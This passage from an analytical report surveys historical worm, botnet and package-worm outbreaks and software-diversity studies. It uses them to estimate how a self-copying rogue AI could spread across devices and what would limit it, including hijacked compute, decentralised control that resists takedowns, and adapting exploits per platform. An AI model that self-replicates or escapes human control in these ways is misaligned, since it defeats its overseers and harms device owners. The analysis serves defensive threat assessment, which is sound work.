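Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. On 19 July, a version that chose different addresses on each machine infected 359,104 hosts in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute. Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted an S-shaped growth curve to their data and found an initial growth rate of 1.6 per hour, which means infections doubled every 26 minutes at first. Staniford and colleagues had found a rate of 1.8 using data from a different network, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes.

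The worm's own programming stopped it at midnight, Universal Time. Its growth was already slowing, so the total is probably not far below the number of machines it could have reached.

Few of the infected computers were professional web servers. The number of active infections rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. A manufacturer's default setting had unintentionally created a large population of computers running the same software. The worm also crashed or restarted some routers, modems and printers, even though they were too different for it to infect.

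A survey by Moore and colleagues can also be used to check the claim that K fell in August because owners had patched their servers. Every day from 24 July, they picked 10,000 of the infected addresses at random and tested whether the server was still vulnerable. When the worm resumed on 1 August, only 32% of the servers that answered had been patched, leaving 68% vulnerable. Staniford and colleagues had inferred from the slower growth that a little under 40% were still vulnerable, so patching alone does not seem to explain the slowdown. The difference may come from servers that owners had switched off or shielded, since neither the survey nor the worm could reach them.

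The survey also found that patching rates for the same software differed widely between countries. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China.

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had issued a patch months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They call this a lower bound because errors in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the addresses under observation. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved congested networks but was too late to prevent many infections.

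The companion report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), estimated that each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute, and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. These figures do not quite agree. In the growth equation, a rate of seven a minute gives a doubling time of 0.693/7 minutes, or about 6 seconds. The report may instead have used the time one machine takes to infect one more, which is 60/7, or about 8.6 seconds. The same substitution would explain why it gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, since an hour divided by 1.6 is 37.5 minutes. By either calculation, Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

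Slammer spread faster than Code Red even though it had about a fifth as many known victims. In the model K = c·s, Slammer's smaller s alone would have made it slower. But each machine infected by Slammer averaged about 4,000 attempts per second, compared with about 11 for Code Red, and this difference of more than 300-fold far outweighed the fivefold difference in the number of targets. Slammer could send copies without waiting for replies because the whole program fitted into a single network packet of 404 bytes. Code Red was about ten times larger and had to wait for each target to respond.

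### Witty: does rarity protect?

Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned in 2003 that it was no longer safe for people who use uncommon software to assume, as they often do, that worms won't reach them. They argued that a worm that could infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a smaller vulnerable population of 20,000 in under an hour.

The Witty worm began spreading on 19 March 2004. It exploited a flaw in firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems, a day after the company had announced the flaw and published a fix. Shannon and Moore estimated that at most 12,000 machines were vulnerable, about one in 360,000 of all possible addresses. The worm had infected almost all of them by the time the outbreak peaked, after roughly 45 minutes. Their owners had all taken the precaution of installing a firewall, and the worm got in through it.

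Witty spread more slowly because vulnerable machines were rare. An infected machine sent 357 packets per second on average, and the average reached 970 at the peak of the spread. With one address in 360,000 vulnerable, it would find a new victim every 6 to 17 minutes. If vulnerable machines had been as common as Slammer's targets, this would have taken about a sixth as long. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who later reconstructed the outbreak, told eWeek that Witty could have spread as fast as Slammer if it had attacked a more widespread product. Even so, Witty had finished spreading before most administrators could have heard of it.

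Witty also had a head start. The telescope recorded 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds, far too many for one copy to have found by chance, so whoever released it had either a list of targets or a set of machines already under control. Starting from a single machine, it would have needed about seven more doublings, which would have taken between half an hour and an hour and a half at the rates above. Rarity would still give no protection against speed, but "within the hour" might no longer be accurate.

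Shannon and Moore treat the count of 12,000 infected machines as a maximum, because machines whose addresses changed could be counted more than once. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, thought it too low. Witty overwrote random parts of its victims' disks, and some machines may have failed before they sent any traffic that a network telescope could detect, while others were behind further firewalls. The disk damage also largely ended the outbreak. Half of the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours, and Shannon and Moore think this was mostly because the worm had crashed them.

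The product's rarity limited the outbreak to a very small fraction of the internet but did almost nothing to protect the people who used it. Rarity may still make an attack less likely, since an attacker has less reason to write a worm for 12,000 machines than for a million. A record of outbreaks can't show how large this effect is, because it leaves out the products that nobody attacked.

The result also depends on how quickly a program can make attempts. If one address in 360,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, a program that chose addresses at random, as Witty did, but tried only one a minute would need about 250 days to find its next victim. The rarity of vulnerable machines would be a serious obstacle to such a program unless it had a better way of finding them.

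### Conficker: six years after the patch

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw that affected every version of Windows then in use. Microsoft had already released a patch, but about a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. A new version of the worm in late December 2008 could also spread through infected USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

A group of companies and researchers soon took over most of the domain names through which the worm's creators sent instructions, and pointed them at sinkholes, servers that logged connections from infected computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Because a computer's IP address can change, they counted the addresses seen in each hour and averaged the counts, to limit double counting. This captures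 only part of the infected population at any moment, but allows fair comparisons between countries and over time.

In the typical country, infections peaked in late 2010, two years after the patch, at about 0.1% of broadband subscribers by this hourly measure. They then fell by about 37% a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. The worm's creators had abandoned it long before, so the slow decline reflects the owners' behaviour rather than a contest with an attacker. In many countries the infection faded more slowly than the use of the vulnerable Windows versions, which suggests people with infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade.

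This is the clearest evidence in the record about differences between countries. Countries where more people used the vulnerable Windows versions had higher peaks, as the model would predict, but the correlation was 0.55, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Asghari and colleagues removed this effect by dividing each country's peak by its share of vulnerable systems. Two national measures, the development of information technology and the use of unlicensed software, then explained 78% of the remaining variation. At equal levels of development, countries with much unlicensed software had about 5.5 times the peak of those with little. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates.

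Countries with national programmes to notify and help the owners of infected machines did no better at removing Conficker than other countries. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, and that others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Neglected machines also seem to be vulnerable to more than one malicious program. Over six weeks in 2014, about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. That figure is imprecise because addresses change and can be shared, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even 6% is high, given how few subscribers had either infection.

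### WannaCry and NotPetya: version differences and stolen passwords

WannaCry, which encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment, spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. According to *WannaCry ransomware attack*, an encyclopedia article, the attack started at 07:44 Universal Time on 12 May 2017 and stopped at 15:03, when the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a domain name that appeared in its code. The domain worked as a kill switch because each new copy tried to contact it and shut down if it got an answer.

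Measurement therefore began only when the worm could no longer spread freely, so there is no good estimate of its doubling time. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a report from the firm where Hutchins worked, counted about 727,000 infected addresses in roughly two weeks of sinkhole data. The firm estimated that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the kill switch took effect and had entered another two to three million afterwards without disrupting them. These estimates depend on assumptions about how often people restart their computers and how many machines share an address.

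Early news coverage blamed Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft no longer supported. Kryptos Logic tested this by releasing the worm from one infected server into a small laboratory network with four other Windows systems, all of which had the flaw:

- Windows XP with Service Pack 2 did not become infected.
- Windows XP with Service Pack 3 crashed at random and did not become infected.
- Windows 7 became infected after several attempts.
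- Windows Server 2008 appeared to have let the attack through, but the researchers could not reproduce an infection.

In a second test, the researchers first installed on each machine the hidden entry point that the worm normally created for itself. Windows 7 again became infected and began spreading the worm, while both XP machines kept crashing and restarting. WannaCry encrypted files on XP as usual when someone ran it directly, but it could not reliably infect XP on its own.

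Four machines in one laboratory are a small sample, especially since the attack succeeded only some of the time even on Windows 7. But data from the real outbreak are consistent with the laboratory results. Ars Technica reported that the security-ratings firm BitSight found 67% of infections on Windows 7. That version also had the most infections in Kaspersky Lab's figures, which cover only its own customers.

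Versions of Windows with the same flaw differed enough that WannaCry's attack worked on some but crashed XP. Birman and Schneider had expected artificial variation to have this effect, but here it came from ordinary differences between versions. The protection depended on the attacker not having tested or corrected the method for XP. A program able to notice the crashes and revise its method might have gone on to infect XP machines, though WannaCry provides no evidence of how hard that would have been.

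Network layout also delayed the worm. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation that showed no sign of infection for the first 72 hours. Its network boundary kept the worm out for six days, until a single infection appeared on 18 May. Little inside the network then stopped the worm from spreading, and by 25 May the organisation had contacted the sinkhole nearly 150,000 times, from what the firm guessed were at least 15,000 machines.

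NotPetya, which followed on 27 June 2017, showed that such a boundary gives little protection when a worm arrives through a trusted channel. It entered organisations through a hijacked update to accounting software popular in Ukraine. Once inside, it used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and collected passwords from infected machines to log in to others, so it could take over even computers patched against that flaw. Because it spread within local networks and did not search the internet at random, researchers could not use network telescopes to count its infections, and the total is much less certain than for Code Red or Slammer.

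### What limited size and what limited speed

The table collects the figures. The totals are not strictly comparable, since some count addresses over half an hour and others over weeks.

| Worm | Susceptible machines | Basis of the count | Speed | Size | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Sun and VAX machines with Berkeley Unix | Logs, site reports and a guess | Across the United States within hours | Hundreds or thousands; 6,000 is a rough estimate | Repairs and disconnection |
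| Code Red, July 2001 | Windows machines with Microsoft's web server | Network telescopes | Doubled in 23 to 26 minutes | About 359,000 in under 14 hours | Built-in stop date |
| Slammer, 2003 | Machines with Microsoft's database software | Network monitors | Doubled in 8.5 seconds as published, about 6 by the growth equation | At least 75,000 | Ran out of targets |
| Witty, 2004 | Machines with one company's firewall products | Network telescope | Almost all targets in 45 minutes | About 12,000 | Ran out of targets, then destroyed its hosts |
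| Conficker, from 2008 | Unpatched or poorly protected Windows machines | Sinkholes | Peaked after two years | Nearly a million still infected after six years | Slow cleaning and replacement |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Unpatched Windows, chiefly Windows 7 | Sinkhole | No reliable doubling time | About 727,000 addresses in two weeks | Kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Windows machines in networks it had entered | No comparable count | No reliable doubling time | Uncertain | Limited reach beyond the networks it had entered |

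Software differences clearly limited how many computers these worms infected. The Morris worm infected only two families of machine, and the six later worms infected only Windows. The best evidence comes from Slammer and Witty, which spread until almost no targets were left, so the number of machines running the flawed product determined how many they infected. Code Red and WannaCry are weaker evidence of a limit, because a switch in each program stopped it while some susceptible machines remained.

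A worm with few targets could still spread quickly. Witty infected about a thirtieth as many computers as Code Red, but it reached nearly all of them in under an hour, while Code Red took most of a day. The rate at which worms tried to infect computers varied so much that it outweighed the effect of the number of targets.

That rate is the figure least likely to apply to a self-copying AI, because Slammer's packet was about ten million times smaller than a four-gigabyte model that would fit on a laptop. Diversity might give defenders time to respond to a program that must send such a large file, though it could not do so against Slammer or Witty.

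The caps, however, applied to particular methods of entry. Slammer's total was the number of machines with one database flaw, and a program that could also use Witty's flaw could have infected both groups of machines. Conficker came closest to changing its methods during an outbreak, although its human developers made the changes. In December 2008 they added two routes that let the worm reach some computers that already had the patch, and it spread faster than before.

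## How botnets and package worms spread across unlike devices

A worm like Slammer uses one method of entry against one group of vulnerable machines, and its outbreak is over within hours. Botnets can last for years, even though their operators lose machines every day as owners restart, clean or replace them and rival criminals try to take them over. A botnet's size therefore depends on how quickly its operators gain and lose machines. They can also add methods of entry when the old ones stop working, so the history of botnets shows how much diversity protects against an opponent who adapts, although in this case the opponents are people, who take weeks or months to adapt.

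### Mirai: one weakness in many products

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected cameras, video recorders, home routers and other internet-connected appliances, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic until they failed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months with a network telescope covering 4.7 million addresses. The telescope received Mirai's probes, which had a recognisable mark, from 55.4 million addresses, about ninety times the largest number of devices infected at once. To avoid overcounting devices, the researchers counted only the addresses that were actively probing at the start of each hour. They identified devices from a separate survey of how machines on the internet respond to connections, but the responses revealed the type or maker only 31.5% of the time.

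Within a minute of Mirai's start, 834 devices were searching for victims. The botnet had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The paper gives a doubling time of 75 minutes, about twice the 37 minutes it cites for Code Red, but no single rate fits Mirai's counts. The counts imply that infections doubled every two or three minutes at first and about every eight hours for the rest of the day. Shortly before Mirai started, a single server had scanned the internet for two hours, and it may have found the first victims.

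The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

These devices came from dozens of manufacturers and contained several types of processor, but they all had a login service open to the internet and a factory-set password that nobody had changed. The published version of Mirai had a list of 62 combinations of user name and password. Its operators kept a copy of the program for each common type of processor, and their server installed the one that matched. To handle the differences in hardware, they therefore had to do little more than compile the same program several times. In Birman and Schneider's terms, this was a configuration attack, a type of attack they expected variety to make worse.

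The mix of products affected where Mirai spread. Before the outbreak, China had 22.5% of the world's devices with the relevant login service, but only 6.5% of the infections in September. Colombia had 1.7% of the devices and 14.0% of the infections. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect the difference comes from which manufacturers sell in each country. A camera whose password was not on Mirai's list was immune until someone added that password.

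Many people tried to add to the list after Mirai's author published the source code on 30 September 2016. The researchers later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The competing versions removed one another from the devices they entered. One version quickly acquired several new sets of passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 by the traffic it generated at a large American internet provider, while the version that ranked first showed no sign of changing. Adapting evidently did not guarantee growth when so many versions were competing for the same devices.

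Mirai peaked in November because some versions began to exploit a flaw in home routers, which let it spread into European networks where it had been rare. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had many of the vulnerable routers, updated them automatically soon after the attack. By 10 December most of the newly infected European networks had dropped back down the infection rankings.

### Kimwolf: many brands, few designs

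The Kimwolf botnet shows how a population of devices can look varied and still be close to a monoculture. It has spread since August 2025, mainly among cheap television boxes that run Android. Its operators sell access to its victims' internet connections and use the devices to flood websites with traffic.

The two main measurements come from security companies. For *Kimwolf Exposed*, the Chinese firm XLab took over one of the domains that infected devices contacted for instructions. It saw about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December 2025, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December, with 2.7 million different addresses across the three days. On 4 December somebody had disabled some of the other control domains, which sent more infected devices to XLab's. XLab therefore treated that day's count as the best lower limit and estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million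 devices.

*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the American start-up Synthient, put the total above two million devices, which used about 12 million IP addresses a week. Neither company could count devices directly, and each probably saw a different part of the botnet. Synthient listed Vietnam among the countries with the most infections, but XLab's top fifteen did not include it.

Two-thirds of the infected devices were Android television boxes with no security built in, according to journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026). Shops sell these boxes under many brand names, but they and the digital photo frames that Kimwolf also infected rely on a handful of circuit-board designs. Devices built on these boards typically accept commands from anything on the same home network without a password. A few model names dominated Synthient's data, so the company suspected that many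 boxes arrive with unwanted software already installed. It bought several boxes and found such software on them.

Home routers normally block connections from outside, but Kimwolf's operators reached these boxes through residential proxy services, which let paying customers send their traffic through other people's home connections. A flaw in one large service, IPIDEA, also let customers reach other devices in those homes, which created a single way into millions of separately owned networks. Synthient warned eleven such services on 17 December 2025, and IPIDEA fixed the flaw on 28 December.

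Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes Kimwolf to the people behind Aisuru, a botnet of Linux devices active since August 2024. When they turned to Android boxes a year later, they used separate code. XLab also attributes the two botnets to one group, though according to Krebs on Security, different groups probably ran them. If Unit 42 and XLab are right, the operators had to do some extra programming to infect Android boxes, but the difference between platforms did not stop them.

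### What takedowns achieved

Most botnets depend on control servers, so authorities usually attack those. This cuts the operators off from the infected devices but leaves the devices as vulnerable as before.

XLab counted at least three takedowns of Kimwolf's control domains by mid-December 2025. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, told Krebs on Security that the botnet grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days after one of these takedowns. XLab's daily count fell to about 200,000, but only because the operators had moved the devices to other servers that XLab could not observe. The operators then started publishing their servers' addresses through a blockchain, a public record that no single company can alter.

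In a larger operation on 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains and servers used by Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, while Canadian and German police acted against the people running them, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices. Bada (2026) reports in *Boîtiers Android TV* that an arrest followed in May, but also that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February. Unit 42 had found this version on 3 February and described backup channels designed to survive this kind of seizure. Its account, updated in August, does not give the number of devices still infected, so it is unclear how much the March operation reduced Kimwolf.

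Another botnet, Popa, ran on the same sort of hardware for even longer. It had made millions of television boxes relay traffic for four years when researchers linked it to the proxy service NetNut in June 2026, Krebs on Security reported. The FBI and Google took down NetNut's network soon afterwards, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026).

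Botnets without central servers are harder to disrupt. Machines infected by Sality passed instructions to one another, and *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) credits this design for the botnet's long survival. The security company CrowdStrike and several authorities broke it up in September 2026. Sality had infected over 15,000 machines, according to *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (Markovic, 2026), so the longest-lasting botnet was also far smaller than Kimwolf.

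Past takedowns probably make similar operations look more effective against a rogue AI than they would be. Seizing a server works because the infected machines depend on it for commands, and Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on a small model to have no such central point. Closing a route of entry, as IPIDEA did, would work against both botnets and such a replicator. Synthient published its findings within days of IPIDEA's fix, too soon to show how much the fix had slowed Kimwolf.

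### Package worms: spreading through a shared channel

Programmers usually build software partly from ready-made components, called packages, which they download from public registries. The largest registry for the language JavaScript is npm, and in September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through it. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found the keys to the developer's npm account, it published infected versions of the developer's packages, which other developers then installed.

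Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the count at over 500. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gave the same figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Cybersecurity Dive reported that GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked new ones that showed signs of the worm. It also reported that, according to researchers at Palo Alto Networks, the attacker had used a language model to write the malicious script.

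A second wave began in November 2025. Monachus Solutions' *Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Worm* (2025) reports more than 800 infected packages and more than 25,000 exposed repositories (online folders that hold a project's code). These figures are provisional because they come from a small company's advisory, written while the worm was still spreading.

Several successors appeared in 2026, and Unit 42 counted the packages in each wave:

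| Date in 2026 | Packages infected | How the wave started |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 4, used to build business software | Trusted access to the registry that was too broadly defined |
| 11 May | 169 by the end of the day | Weaknesses in one project's automated publishing system |
| 19 May | 323 in about an hour | One maintainer's account |
| 1 June | At least 32 | One employee's account |

On 12 May somebody published the worm's source code, so the later waves may be the work of other people.

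Differences between developers' machines gave little protection. A JavaScript package is meant to run on any common operating system, and everybody who uses it gets the same file from the same place. The April version of the worm also checked each machine's operating system and processor and fetched a matching runtime environment. The wave of 11 May reached packages in the main Python registry as well as JavaScript ones. A flaw in a shared package can also expose many unlike machines, but the attackers did not need one.

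None of these counts measures how many computers the worms entered. Unit 42 estimated that the packages infected on 11 May had 520 million downloads in the affected window, but downloads are a poor measure of infected machines because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and one office may account for thousands of downloads.

The central registry that spread the worms also gave defenders one place to stop them. GitHub could withdraw an infected package for everybody at once, whereas nobody can change the default passwords on half a million cameras that way. The worms were also easy to notice. In the June wave, a file grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, which Unit 42 considered a reliable warning sign in itself. The weights of even a small AI model are about a thousand times larger than that enlarged file.

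### Hijacked cryptocurrency mining

Kimwolf's operators needed internet connections, which almost any device can supply. A rogue AI would also need computing power, and *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. The nearest precedent for using malware to get computing power is illicit cryptocurrency mining, in which criminals make other people's machines do calculations that earn digital coins. Most such malware mines Monero, a currency designed so that ordinary processors can mine it competitively.

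Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, analysed about 1.2 million samples of mining malware and traced payments to the criminals' accounts. They linked over 4.4% of all Monero to illicit mining. This is a substantial share of the currency's computing power, but the payment records don't show what kinds of machines did the work.

Studies of Smominru, a mining botnet that spread among Windows machines, give more detail about the hardware. Proofpoint (2018), in *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, used a sinkhole to count more than 526,000 infected machines and believed that most were servers. Guardicore (2019), in *The Massive Propagation of the Smominru Botnet*, examined the operators' records of about 90,000 machines infected in one month. Of these, 85% ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, both old versions by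 then. Most were small servers with one to four processor cores, and only a couple of hundred had more than eight. About a quarter had been infected more than once, which suggests that their owners had removed the malware without fixing the weakness that let it in.

Criminals who wanted computing power mostly got old and weak machines, though they had every reason to prefer powerful ones. The weak machines were still useful because mining can be split across many computers, and a slow one just earns less. Low memory is a bigger obstacle to running an AI model, so the size of a mining botnet overestimates how many machines could host a capable one. Mining and running a model both keep a processor busy for long periods, which gives owners a chance to notice.

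### What set the ceilings

Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could be infected again. In this case, the model predicts that the infected share of susceptible devices settles at 1 − 1/R₀. If owners restarted their devices once a week, for example, a doubling time of 75 minutes would give an R₀ of about 94, and 99% of susceptible devices would carry Mirai at any moment. Even with a doubling time of eight hours, R₀ would be nearly 16 and the share about 94%. Restarts alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Mirai levelled off below 300,000 devices. It probably did so because it had already found most of the reachable devices that used a password on its list.

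Differences between devices did set that limit, but mainly differences in passwords and open services rather than in processors or brands. The limit also held only while the methods of entry stayed the same. Exploiting one more flaw roughly doubled the botnet's size within days.

Mirai's later decline had more to do with how networks were administered. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the networks where it shrank lost about 233,000 infected devices, while those where it grew gained about 10,500. Telefónica Colombia, the worst affected, lost 98.5% of its infections. Antonakakis and colleagues think this points to action by some internet providers. Ten networks had held 44% of all infections, a concentration that had helped Mirai spread but also meant a few companies could remove a large part of the botnet.

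It is harder to tell what limited Kimwolf's size. The botnet could not infect Apple phones or Windows laptops, so it could grow no larger than the number of Android devices of the few designs it relied on. It is not known whether it came near that limit. Synthient found about 6 million vulnerable addresses among IPIDEA's connections, but each infected device used about six addresses per week, so the number of boxes behind those addresses could be much smaller. Synthient also observed that Kimwolf usually infected a vulnerable box within minutes after the box joined the service. This suggests that the supply of reachable boxes was the main constraint in late 2025, and that takedowns affected the botnet's size for only a few days at a time.

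How far each wave of the package worms could spread depended on how many packages the stolen accounts could publish and how quickly the registry's staff reacted. Differences between the machines that installed the packages do not appear to have limited any of the waves.

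## How much software unlike machines share

Mirai and Kimwolf spread among products with different brand names because those products had passwords or circuit boards in common. The case for diversity depends on machines that look different also having different flaws. If a flaw in one platform makes the same flaw in another more likely, a network with ten platforms has less protection than it would if their flaws were independent. Researchers have measured this overlap by having many people write the same program and by counting the flaws that operating systems share.

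### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the late 1970s, engineers proposed a way to make software more reliable, called N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the same program, the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

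In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing their work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

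Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct answers on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one if failures were independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those inputs.

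The programmers had evidently made similar mistakes without copying each other. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several people checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

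The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and they responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment also measured accidental failures on random inputs, whereas an intruder searches for an input that causes a failure. An intruder might easily find a shared fault that random testing hits once in a million tries. But most faults of this kind only produce a wrong answer and don't let anyone into the machine.

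### Flaws shared between operating systems

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, studied security flaws in 11 server operating systems from four families: Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD (the descendants of Berkeley Unix). They took records for 1994 to 2011 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. After removing 293 unclear, disputed or duplicate entries, they had 2,270 flaws. For each of the 55 possible pairs of systems, they counted the flaws that the database listed for both.

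They also repeated the count for a stripped-down server, leaving out flaws in optional applications and flaws that an intruder could not use over a network. This second count is closer to the number of flaws a worm could use. The table gives both counts for some of the pairs.

| Pair | Flaws in each system | Shared flaws | Shared, stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
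| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 6 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

Operating systems in the same family shared many flaws, because new versions reuse old code. About 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 also affected Windows 2003. Systems from different families shared very few. On stripped-down servers, only seven flaws in 18 years affected four or more of the 11 systems. Three of those seven let an intruder take control. The other four were in the software for basic internet functions, which every system needs, and three of those four could only make a machine stop responding.

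Garcia and colleagues then checked whether past records could identify a good combination. Using data up to 2009, they chose OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003 as a varied set. Over the next two years, the database listed 275 flaws for Windows 2003 alone but only two that affected more than one of the four. Their first study, *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance*, had used about 15 years of data and also found few shared flaws for several combinations.

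These counts may make diversity look more protective than it is. The researchers selected flaws that the database had filed under an operating system, so they could have missed flaws filed under a component that several systems include. They found one such gap in the entry for a 2008 flaw in widely used internet address-lookup software. The database listed the flaw for five of the 11 systems, but the entry also linked to the websites of three others, which would presumably have been vulnerable if they ran that software. Garcia and colleagues also cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 security notices from 2000 to 2010, covering all kinds of software, in which 21% of the flaws affected products from more than one vendor.

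Other errors overstate the overlap between systems. The database sometimes lists a system as vulnerable when nobody has confirmed it, and even a real shared flaw may need a different attack on each system. The study also groups all releases of a system together, although particular releases of two systems may have less in common.

### Why both findings can be true

Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs fail together more often than chance predicts. Garcia and colleagues showed that some pairs of operating systems have few flaws in common. Both findings can be true, because failures can be far from independent and still seldom coincide. Garcia and colleagues make this point about Knight and Leveson's 1986 data, and it can be checked from the published counts. An average program in that experiment failed on about 702 inputs in a million. Two programs picked at random failed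 together on about 13, but if failures were independent, the figure would be only 0.4. A second version therefore made total failure about 54 times rarer, a large benefit but much smaller than the nearly 2,000-fold improvement that independence would have given.

The two studies also compared different things. The 27 programs all solved the same problem, so their programmers had many chances to make the same mistakes. Windows and Linux do much of their internal work differently, and the flaws they share tend to be in functions where both must follow a common standard.

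Red Hat and Windows 2003 shared two flaws, but each had hundreds. Having few flaws in common therefore protects mainly against an intruder with a single method. An AI that adapts to its targets can use different flaws on each platform, so the overlap mostly determines how much work it saves when it moves between them.

AI may also make diverse software cheaper to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing every program several times had largely confined the method to safety-critical systems, and that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

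### Shared parts beneath varied systems

Machines with different operating systems often run some of the same software components. Log4j, for example, is a free component that programs written in Java use to record their activity. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on affected machines. Java programs are meant to work on any common operating system, so the flaw exposed both Windows and Linux servers. Google researchers found that over 35,000 Java packages, about 8% of those in the main public registry, depended on the vulnerable code. Most depended on it indirectly, through another package, and their users often didn't know Log4j was there.

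This made the flaw slow to remove. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that reviewed the episode in 2022, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Log4j had the disadvantages of both uniformity and variety, because one flaw exposed a huge number of machines, but each product containing Log4j needed its own update. Even so, the board found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

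The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident, but it shows how many machines a shared component can reach. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Code Red had taken most of a day to reach far fewer machines, whereas this update arrived through software that customers trusted and had chosen to install.

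Differences in software did limit the damage. Apple and Linux machines kept working, and the 8.5 million affected were less than 1% of all Windows machines, since most people don't use CrowdStrike's product. But a component that runs on a small share of all machines can still run on a very large share of the important ones. CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was much greater than the percentage of machines affected suggests.

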